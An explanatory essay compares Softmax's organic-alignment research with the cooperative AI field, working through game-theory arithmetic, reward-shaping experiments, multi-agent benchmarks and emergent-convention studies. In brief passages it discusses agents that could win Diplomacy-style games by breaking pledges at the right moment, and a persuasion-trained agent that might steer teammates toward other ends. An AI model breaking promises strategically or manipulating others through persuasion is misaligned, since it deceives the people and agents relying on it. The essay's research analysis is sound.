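# Softmax and the cooperative AI research tradition

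## What Softmax and cooperative AI each mean by cooperation

Softmax is a research company in San Francisco that studies how groups of AI agents come to share goals. In this literature, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. Most alignment work concerns one AI system and the people who instruct it, but Softmax starts with groups of agents.

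Cooperative AI is a research field older than Softmax. Its researchers, at DeepMind, several universities and a charity called the Cooperative AI Foundation, mostly study how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains when their goals partly differ. Softmax shares much of the field's vocabulary and some of its training methods, but it wants agents to end up with the same fundamental goal.

### Organic alignment

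*Align to flourish*, Softmax's April 2025 mission statement, starts from the premise that alignment between individuals always comes down to shared fundamental goals. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another in a group also come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. Softmax models this on the body, where liver and muscle cells do very different daily work but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism well. Together, the cells make up a new individual whose goals are not simply the sum of theirs. Softmax also counts families, animal packs, guilds and nations as examples.

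The body is a slightly favourable example for the theory. Its cells normally descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes, so they have a common evolutionary interest before any of them specialise. People in a guild start with much less in common, and AI agents from rival companies might too.

Softmax contrasts its work with hierarchical alignment, its name for alignment by control, in which an AI follows a person's intent or a set of rules. In his first interview about the company, excerpted in the Alignment Forum post *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, co-founder Emmett Shear said that most companies building large models take this approach. His alternative was a group of peers who find their role in a greater whole and keep their individual identities. The objection to control is that it fails once the person or the rules at the top are wrong.

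Shear founded the company with David Bloomin and Adam Goldstein. According to Softmax's *Who we are*, Shear had founded and run the streaming site Twitch and was, very briefly, interim chief executive of OpenAI. Bloomin spent two decades building infrastructure at Google, Facebook and Asana. Goldstein studied how cells signal to each other in the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, and he brought the organic alignment thesis into the company's research on groups of agents. He is now a board member and "founder emeritus". The company had ten people at the time of Shear's interview and now lists 23 besides its board. Softmax describes itself as an independent research lab with a small group of backers.

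Softmax's 2025 plan was to first train agents that could align with each other in small groups, inside simple game-like worlds, and test its theory there. Groups that succeeded would act as larger agents, and their collective behaviour would become the training ground for more capable agents. This process would repeat until the agents could enter into organic alignment with humans. Because humans join only at the last stage, the earlier stages provide evidence only about how AIs get along with each other.

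Softmax's work has moved from research simulations towards public competition. It began with Metta AI, an open-source grid world, followed by a set of team games called the Alignment League Benchmark. By 2026 the company was running open leagues. Its home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, invites people to pair up with a coding agent (an AI that writes software), build a player and enter it in ranked matches with public replays. Outsiders can also publish their own games, which Softmax calls coworlds. Softmax justifies the change of format by arguing that today's AIs train on static, single-player problems, while alignment in the real world is social and keeps changing. It also promises that the cooperation and negotiation an agent learns in the leagues will carry over to the real world, but gives no measurements to support this.

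Softmax has also changed its central claim. It now sums up its science by saying that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with people are the kinds that stay aligned with each other. This claim could turn out to be false, unlike the 2025 statement, which was a definition. For example, a group of AIs might be loyal to one another and indifferent to everybody else.

### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, sets out the field's programme, organised around four capacities that agents need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means predicting what others will do and working out what they believe and want. Communication means passing on information that others can use and have reason to trust. Commitment is the ability to make promises or threats that others find credible. Institutions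 are the shared rules, from informal conventions to courts and markets, that make cooperation easier to sustain.

None of the four requires an agent to care about anyone, so they would serve two self-interested traders as well as two friends. The field has a practical reason for wanting this. In *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, students consider whether they would choose an AI assistant that always puts the common good first or one that does what is best for them. The foundation expects most people and companies to want an assistant that negotiates good deals and protects their interests. A cooperative agent can't prevent disasters if nobody deploys it, so the foundation looks for designs that people would also choose to use. It concedes that how to formally define a cooperative agent is still an open research question.

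### The games

Both groups study cooperation by letting agents learn in games. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment. Each agent's situation then changes as the others learn, so a policy that worked earlier may fail once the others have adapted to it.

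A common-interest game gives every player the same score. Two people carrying a sofa through a doorway are in roughly this position, because neither gains from the other's failure and their only difficulty is coordinating. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses the example of two friends choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to Bach together, the first friend gets 2 points and the second gets 1. If they go to Stravinsky together, the scores are reversed. If they split up, both get 0.

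Against an opponent with a fixed policy, an agent can try many policies over a thousand rounds and keep the best. If the opponent learns, the agent can also influence what it learns. Suppose the friend who prefers Stravinsky knows that the other is a reinforcement learner, and always picks Stravinsky. The learner is never rewarded for choosing Bach, so it learns to choose Stravinsky too. Researchers use the term opponent shaping for choosing a policy based on how the other agent learns. It appeals to cooperative AI researchers because it could in theory get agents to cooperate even when someone else controls their design and goals. But it can also just get one player the outcome it prefers, as in the concert example.

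Conflict is sharper in the prisoner's dilemma, which FORRT, an open-science teaching project, traces through Deutsch's experiments on what makes people trust each other. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With a common set of payoffs, the row player's points first, the game is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
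| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 1 + 4*p* on average and cooperating earns 3*p*, so defecting earns 1 + *p* more for any *p*. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone.

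In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* extended the idea to sequential social dilemmas, in which agents act over many steps and cooperation is a way of behaving that they have to learn. How cooperative the agents became depended on the environment and on their cognitive capacity.

An institution or repeated play can resolve the dilemma without making the players any less selfish. If an institution fines every defector 2.5 points, defecting earns 2.5 against a cooperator and loses 1.5 against a defector. Cooperating still earns 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases. For repeated play, suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects at once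 gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so with these payoffs an expected length of two rounds is enough to sustain cooperation between two selfish players.

### Changing the players

Softmax would rather change what the players want. Suppose each player comes to value the other's points as much as its own. The outcome is then worth 6 to each player if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. The dilemma becomes a common-interest game, and each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

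Giving some weight to the other player's points may not be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Let *k* be that weight. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*k* and defecting 5, so cooperating is better only if *k* exceeds two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*k* and defecting 1 + *k*, so *k* need only exceed one quarter. At a weight of one half, each player prefers to defect against a cooperator and to cooperate with a defector, and the game becomes a contest over who gives way. Biologists use similar arithmetic in kin selection, the theory that evolution favours helping relatives when the benefit to them, scaled by relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. In *Metta Learning*, a talk on the simulation work, Bloomin names kin selection as the inspiration for having agents share rewards.

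Adding up points is only a proxy for what Softmax means by cooperation, because the company holds that the goals of a real whole are more than the sum of its members' goals. No payoff table captures that, and it is hard to tell what would count as observing it in a simulation.

People who share a goal can still fail to achieve it if they don't coordinate. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for Softmax, discusses an online poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. Those who press red survive, while those who press blue survive only if more than half of all voters press blue. Among 100 voters, everyone lives if 51 press blue, but 49 people die if only 49 do. A voter who cares only about surviving should press red, but one who wants everyone to live should vote with the expected majority, and so has to predict how the others will vote. The death toll is highest when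 blue just misses a majority, which can happen even if every voter wants everyone to live.

Agarwal also put the poll to language models. Models that answered quickly tended to choose blue, while models that reasoned at length or had heavy training in formal problem-solving more often chose red. Agarwal warns that small changes of wording can flip the answers, so the results are weak evidence about the models' values, but they do explain what Softmax wants to add. Agarwal proposes training agents by reinforcement in social settings, rewarding them for reasoning well about other reasoners and for staying in "cooperative equilibria that survive contact with incentives". The skills to train include bargaining, reputation, credible commitment and institutional constraint. This is very close to the agenda Dafoe and colleagues set out in 2020.

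Cooperative AI research sometimes changes agents' goals too. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation teaches work on inequity aversion, which builds a dislike of unequal outcomes into agents. The two traditions therefore differ in emphasis, since cooperative AI usually takes goals as given, while Softmax sees cooperation itself as a change of goals.

The disagreement matters most when an agent acts on someone's behalf. If the agent that values both players' points equally meets a selfish one, the selfish agent defects. The caring agent still cooperates, because a joint total of 5 beats a joint total of 2, and the person it represents gets nothing. The foundation makes a related point in an exercise that asks why, without outside pressure and agreements between companies, AI companies would avoid training inequity aversion into their agents. Softmax has a partial reply. Its definition requires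 mutual dependence, which a one-off encounter lacks, and Agarwal wants agents that "supercooperate with other supercooperators" and are not naive about the rest. Such an agent needs a reliable way to identify other supercooperators, which makes the older programme's concern with understanding and commitment relevant again.

### What Softmax draws on

In its April 2025 reading guide, *research that inspires us*, Softmax says that agents must be able to cooperate with others they have not yet cohered with, and that the first interdependence comes through trade and game theory. Softmax calls this interdependence "the seed of care", which can grow over time into full alignment. On this view, the mixed-motive bargaining that most cooperative AI research studies is a first stage that may grow into organic alignment.

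Cooperation may not grow into care. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two egoists can cooperate indefinitely without caring about each other, and an observer who saw only their moves could not tell them from friends. The difference would appear when the chance of another round dropped below one half. Early reports from Softmax's simulations don't distinguish the two cases. Lakin wrote in *Alignment first, intelligence later* (2025) that Softmax's small virtual agents tend to discover stable roles that support the group, but self-interested traders specialise too. Lakin is also a friend of the company and has received research funding from it.

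The second influence is biology, chiefly through Levin, who is interested in collective intelligence in living matter. The title of his talk *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life* refers to the idea that the material bodies are made of already has some agency. Softmax extends this idea to larger and smaller scales. It holds that cells, organisms, tribes and nests can all be modelled as having beliefs, and that an ant nest is as real as an ant. It leaves open whether something that can be modelled as having beliefs actually has them.

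Softmax also sees a need for open-ended learning, the study of systems that keep acquiring new abilities without a fixed end point, because of the moving target described above. Ordinary reinforcement learning repeats what has worked in similar situations, but among other learners those situations may not recur, so agents have to learn how to learn. They also have to search for good ways of exploring, which is harder than learning a single way to explore. Cooperative AI researchers met the same difficulty and developed opponent shaping, which models the other learner directly. Softmax is betting on a more general learning process, something "as powerful as evolution or culture". The Alignment Forum post listed Levin among the company's collaborators, along with Ken Stanley and Jeff Clune, who are both known for work on open-ended learning.

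Softmax's *Essays and research* lists "The Field of AI Alignment", an October 2026 survey by Bloomin and Shear that covers what each of the main approaches assumes, who works on it, who funds it and where it is weakest. An outside overview, Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, puts Softmax among groups that look for alternatives to aligning one agent at a time and that treat institutions, markets and cultures as things to align. The outputs it lists for that cluster include "Collective cooperative intelligence", co-written by Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who also co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with Dafoe.

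## Training agents to cooperate and testing them with strangers

In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating may be easier or harder to learn than defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this difference with two small video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, each wolf within a set distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are that close.

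The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit kept an agent out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removals short. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents had no reason to fire and did not learn to. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when a joint catch paid a larger bonus and when they could be farther apart and still share it.

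The researchers then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and averaged the scores into payoff tables. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more often, because that takes more skill than hunting alone.

One of Softmax's main claims is that under organic alignment, a smarter agent is more capable of aligning itself. The results from these games give some reason to doubt this, because extra capability helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder, and in Gathering that was aggression. The results don't refute the claim, since the agents were tiny by today's standards and Leibo and colleagues were not trying to produce organic alignment. But Softmax would need to show why its agents would use their extra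 ability to cooperate.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, even though a longer future makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent has to spend time removing its rival before it can collect the extra apples.

### Changing the rewards

Another option is to leave the game alone and change what the agents find rewarding. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, where *r* is the agent's own points and *s* is the other player's, the agent learns from

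*U* = *r* − *α* · max(*s* − *r*, 0) − *β* · max(*r* − *s*, 0)

The weight *α* penalises an agent for falling behind, much like envy, and *β* penalises it for being ahead, much like guilt. In larger groups, the agent averages these penalties over all the others.

Players in a video game earn points at different moments, so the agents compared running totals that slowly faded. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of only 0.05. Even a guilt weight this small can matter, because the agent receives a penalty for the same apple on many successive steps. For example, if the totals faded by 5% per step (an invented rate), the guilt penalties for an apple that nobody else matched would add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, as much as the apple was worth.

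Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, waste keeps building up in the water that feeds a field, and apples grow there only if the water is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better by staying among the apples and letting the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

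Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt solved Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more. Envy didn't help there, but it worked well in Harvest, where a single envious agent could get the group to cooperate by fining the others for taking too much. The fines used up a huge amount of what the group had earned, so this was a very wasteful way to cooperate.

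When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, so much of the effect seems to come from giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up only many steps later. Guilt also worked only when most of the group had it, and they describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

Softmax's simulation also changes rewards, but through kinship. In Metta AI, agents harvest diamonds, turn them into energy and use the energy at an altar to get reward. They can give each other energy, or attack and steal. Each pair of agents has a kinship score, which may be random or depend on teams and clans, and agents share reward with their kin. Softmax intends agents to learn to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. It also planned to add mate selection, in which agents would give something up to share future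 rewards.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, at a university in Brussels, worked on a similar idea in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025). Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas in networks. Each agent had a genotype, and its reward depended on how closely it was related to the others.

Softmax's project description gives no formula for sharing reward. In the simplest version, described in the previous section, an agent receives its own points plus *k* times its partner's. The table compares this with inequity aversion in the same prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the value of cooperating, the value of defecting, and the better choice, in that order.

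| What the agent values | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 3 or 5: defect | 0 or 1: defect |
| Kinship, *k* = 0.5 | 4.5 or 5: defect | 2.5 or 1.5: cooperate |
| Kinship, *k* = 0.8 | 5.4 or 5: cooperate | 4 or 1.8: cooperate |
| Envy 1, guilt 0.5 | 3 or 2.5: cooperate | −5 or 1: defect |

The pattern at one half is nearly the opposite of what most people would want. Some pairs in Metta could fall in this middle range, because Metta deliberately includes distant kin. Inequity aversion produces a more sensible pattern, in which the agent does what it expects the other agent to do. However, two such agents that expect each other to defect will both keep defecting.

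The two-thirds threshold for *k* depends on how tempting it is to defect. Leibo and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, and any *k* above one third is enough in that version. So no single level of kinship guarantees cooperation, and a designer would have to know the strongest temptation the agents will meet.

Softmax could avoid the awkward middle range by giving everyone full kinship, so that all agents share one score. Hughes and colleagues argue against training on a group reward because it rewards an agent for what others did. The agent therefore learns little about its own contribution, and this gets worse as the group grows. The agents also adapt too closely to the partners they trained with. In realistic settings, the designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy.

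### Getting selfish agents to cooperate

Kinship rewards copy a mechanism from living things. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, instead considers how AIs differ from living things. For example, one program may be able to read another's code before deciding how to treat it.

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1 point, so even selfish players gain nothing by switching.

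Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because one extra space in the code would end cooperation. A more tolerant program could run the other's code and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever unless each sometimes cooperated without checking. Modern AI agents are even harder to check, since their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

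The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* pursues a similar aim with language models. It presents four mechanisms that make mutually beneficial outcomes stable without changing what the agents want. It doesn't rely on agents' values because, in an open system, some participants won't receive the same moral instructions, and an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff may not survive stronger optimisation. Kinship rewards have the same problem, because Softmax can set *k* only for agents it trains.

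### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that trained together may cooperate only because they know each other's habits. DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021 and expanded in a second version in 2022, tests for this by placing trained agents among partners they have never met. It separates the rules of a game from the other players, so researchers can change either one and see whether the agents still cooperate.

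Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and ran it as a contest in 2024 (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025). In their resident tests, most of the group follows the policy under test and a few strangers join, which shows whether the policy's cooperation can withstand free riders. In their visitor tests, the policy joins an established group as a minority, which shows whether it can pick up local customs.

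The agents played in five kinds of text-based stories. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, competed in a reality show, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. The strike is the clearest social dilemma. If enough workers strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each worker can earn more in the meantime by staying on the job.

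Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google language model from 2024, and the teams wrote only the code around it, which handled things like memory and arithmetic. The final scenarios and many of the partners were new to the agents.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the contest's baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

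These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The model was small and sometimes failed to produce relevant text. There were only 14 final scenarios. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that some agents had adapted too closely to those. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with a stronger model.

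More recent work suggests that developers can train an agent to persuade others to cooperate. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue. When they placed this agent among four untrained teammates, the cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. Although the agent had trained on only one game, it completed 91.5% of trades in a survival simulation, against 21.6% for the baseline. The guilty agents in Cleanup needed most of the group to be like them, whereas this agent increased cooperation even when it was the only trained member. However, an agent that can persuade its teammates to cooperate may also be able to persuade them to do other things.

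### Softmax's leagues

Softmax also tests agents with unfamiliar partners. *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes games in which the company draws random teams from a pool of submitted policies to find out which policies make their teams do better. Because the partners keep changing, a policy can't succeed by learning the habits of one fixed team.

Softmax's *CoGames* defines the main score, value over replacement policy, as the score when a policy plays minus the average score when only other policies from the pool play. Suppose four-agent teams average 40 points without a new policy and 46 with it. The new policy's value is then 6 points. If teams with it averaged 37, its value would be −3.

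Softmax wants the benchmark to measure both how smart an agent is and how good a teammate it is, but this score combines the two. To continue the invented example, suppose each agent usually brings in 10 points. A policy that ignores its teammates and brings in 16 is worth 6 points, the same as a policy that brings in the usual 10 and helps each of its three teammates bring in 12.

The benchmark's first game was Cogs vs Clips, in which a team of agents called Cogs gathers resources and defends a colony against automated opponents called Clips. A later version gave the agents four roles, such as miner and scout, none of which could succeed alone. The agents can communicate only through movement and a few visual emotes. These constraints make coordination difficult, but the team receives one collective score, so an agent never has to choose between its own points and the team's. This makes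 Cogs vs Clips a common-interest game, which can test whether agents can work together but not whether they would sacrifice some of their own interests to cooperate. Melting Pot and Concordia can test this because their players have separate interests. Softmax planned to extend the benchmark to agents that have to develop shared goals instead of starting with them.

By the end of May 2026, Softmax had replaced the CoGames software with Coworld, according to the final release of *cogames* (2026). Softmax's *Observatory* lists 44 Coworld games, and Cogs vs Clips is still among them. Many of the others put players' interests in conflict. In Cogsul, language-model agents talk, give each other points called hearts, and elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. In Cogherence, they mine resources, negotiate without binding promises and bid for hearts at auction.

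Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over Europe. Before each round of moves, the agents send non-binding public and private messages. They can also make formal pledges, such as to stay out of a province, and the game records each broken pledge as a "stab". An agent wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. If nobody does in time, each agent's score depends on its share of the centres.

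These games test bargaining and trust, which Cogs vs Clips leaves out, but they are almost purely competitive. Cogsul and Cogherence have a single winner, and in Cogplomacy a power can only increase its share of the centres by reducing the share held by the rest. Two players can gain from an alliance, but only at the expense of others. In a social dilemma like Cleanup, by contrast, everyone can do better at once. Cogplomacy also hides which policy is playing which power, so a policy can't carry a reputation from one game to the next, and an agent has little to lose by breaking a promise near the end of a game.

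The Cogplomacy leaderboard ranks seven policies, submitted under five names. Each policy is a prompt for Anthropic's Claude, so the ranking compares ways of instructing a model, much as Concordia compared code written around one model. The ranking measures success at Diplomacy, so a policy could rank high by keeping promises or by breaking them at the right moment. The records of broken pledges could help distinguish the two if Softmax analysed them.

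Softmax has published designs and leaderboards for its games, but its own pages list no experimental papers. Its research page contains only essays, and its *Media* page lists talks and interviews, including a July 2025 technical overview of its training methods. The closest thing to a published result is Agarwal's informal comparison of language models on the button poll.

Softmax already has most of what it would need to test whether agents trained with shared rewards will help strangers. It could train groups of agents in Metta at several levels of kinship, then place agents from each group among unrelated agents in a game where they lose points by helping. If the agents trained with more kinship still helped more, that would be evidence that shared rewards had taught them a tendency to help that extends beyond their kin.

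## How agents develop signals and norms

Agents cooperate more easily when they can predict what their partners will do. In research on emergent communication, designers give agents a way to send messages but no language, and the agents develop meanings for the messages during training.

### A language of one bit

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues based an early experiment on a riddle. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes him to a room that contains only a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch, and he can announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. If he is right, everyone goes free and the agents score 1 point. If he is wrong, everyone dies and the agents score −1. The prisoners have no other contact, so each visitor can pass only one bit to the next, by leaving the switch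 on or off.

With three prisoners, the agents found a simple code. From the third day on, the switch showed whether one or two different prisoners had already visited. A newcomer who saw the setting for "two" knew he was the third and announced that all three had visited.

Such codes are hard to find by trial and error, because sending a message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller problem. One agent sees a random bit *s* and sends a message. The other sees a random bit *t* and chooses a bit *a* as its action. Both score 1 if *s* + *t* + *a* is even and −1 if it is odd. As long as the receiver ignores the messages, the average score is 0 whatever the sender sends, so the sender has no reason to prefer one message to another.

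The researchers solved this by connecting the agents' neural networks during training. The sender transmitted a number instead of a bit, and the receiver's error passed back through the channel and adjusted the sender's message directly. Random noise in the channel pushed the numbers into two separate clusters. After training, they removed the connection and rounded each message to on or off.

With three prisoners, even trial-and-error agents found the best strategy within 5,000 games. With four, connected agents that also shared one network did best, while trial-and-error agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. In another task, each agent had to convey a handwritten digit to its partner in four one-bit messages. The connected agents invented a binary code for the digits, but the trial-and-error agents failed to learn one.

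These were common-interest games, so no agent could gain by sending false signals. The most successful agents also shared a network, which makes it much easier to agree on a code than it would be for agents with separate networks.

### Signals that nobody uses

An informative message may have no effect on anyone. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found this in games where two agents' interests partly conflicted. The payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw them and could exchange free messages before acting. The researchers measured how much a message *m* revealed about the sender's next action *a*:

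*SC* = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) · log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and it is 0 if the two are unrelated. In games with two actions per player, the agents scored 0.202, so they seemed to be announcing their moves. The researchers then trained agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. These agents still scored 0.198, even though they could not have learned anything from each other's messages.

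The signals were a by-product of the design. One network produced both actions and messages, and the features it used to choose an action also shaped the message. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers lost little by ignoring the messages, because they could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which messages carry information, from positive listening, in which they change what the receiver does. To test for listening, they recommend changing a message and checking whether the receiver acts differently. Switching the channel off is a worse test because it gives the receiver's neural network unfamiliar input, which can make it fail even if the messages were useless.

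Agents in Cogs vs Clips are limited to signaling through emotes and movements. Softmax expects these limits to force agents to learn shared conventions, partly in earlier training and partly during play. This is harder than the switch riddle because teammates may come from different developers and may never have trained together. Softmax also wants agents to make their intentions legible, but this achieves little if their teammates don't pay attention. Softmax could test whether emotes help by replacing them with random ones before teammates see them and comparing the scores. Movement is harder to test because walking towards a mine both signals an agent's intention and brings it closer to the mine.

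### Learning to enforce a rule

Norms can give a selfish agent a reason to behave well because a group upholds them by approval or punishment, though its members have to learn how to punish. A signal gives the agent no such reason, even if everyone understands it.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents in a world full of berries. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the berries it eats become worth only 1 point each. By then it has usually eaten many others, so it is very hard for the agent to learn which colour is poisonous.

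Agents can also hit each other with a beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour, and an agent that then hits the eater gains 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboos, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a second taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule".

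Groups with a taboo on the poison learned to avoid it, while groups with no taboos never did. By the end of training, the groups with the taboo also scored more in total, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Punishing an offender lowers the group's total by 20 points, while a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry. A punishment therefore raises the group's total if it prevents a poisoning that would have affected at least seven berries.

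The silly rule helped further, and groups with both taboos earned the most in the middle of training. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries than the groups with one taboo, despite having twice as many kinds to avoid. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice, since chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, and a second taboo produces more offenders to practise on. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents learn more easily which berries to avoid. When the researchers tested agents one at a time in an empty room, those from the two-taboo groups were readier to punish an offender and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berries.

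The gain in total earnings was temporary. Only two of ten training stages showed a clear difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing. The study's preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), states that the study does not show how norms emerge. The experiment explains how a group might learn to uphold a rule it already has.

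### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of language models can settle on a convention without a designer choosing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from the same list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the instructions did not mention a wider group.

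The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Every group eventually agreed on one name. Groups running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer than the others, which agreed by about round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Agents settled on some names far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. In a simpler test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The bias came from how they reacted to failure. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became more common, and more agents met it in successful encounters.

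Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, so one committed agent was enough.

These results support Softmax's emphasis on groups, since tests of single agents would have missed the bias. They also show that a group can agree on something for no good reason. This is harmless when agents are choosing letters, but they could settle more important questions the same way.

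Critics replied that language models may just be repeating what they have read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective bias and the tipping points. Reading about the game might teach a model to repeat a successful name, but it hardly explains why M should beat Q. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) still describes social simulation with language models as unreliable, because the agents behave inconsistently and show biases. That is a good reason not to use the agents as stand-ins for people, but Ashery and colleagues were studying groups of AIs for their own sake. The more serious limitation is that the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones.

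### The red and blue buttons

Agarwal discusses a button poll in which blue voters die unless they are the majority. This poll also has two possible conventions. The table shows what one voter's choice changes in a poll of 100 voters.

| Blue votes among the other 99 | The voter presses red | The voter presses blue |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | The voter lives and the blue voters die | The voter dies with them |
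| Exactly 50 | The voter lives and 50 others die | Everyone lives |
| 51 or more | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |

For a voter who only wants to survive, red weakly dominates blue, which means that it is never worse and sometimes better. A voter who values all lives equally has to weigh the first two rows against each other. Blue costs one extra life in the first row and saves 50 in the second, so it reduces expected deaths if

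50 · *P*(exactly 50) > *P*(49 or fewer)

Agarwal mentions this exception in a footnote but expects red to be the better choice under most assumptions. That seems too favourable to red. If every number of blue votes from 0 to 99 is equally likely, both sides of the inequality equal one half and the voter should be indifferent. If each of the others tosses a fair coin, the left side is about 4 and the right side is one half, so blue is clearly better. Red is better if the voter is confident of a red majority.

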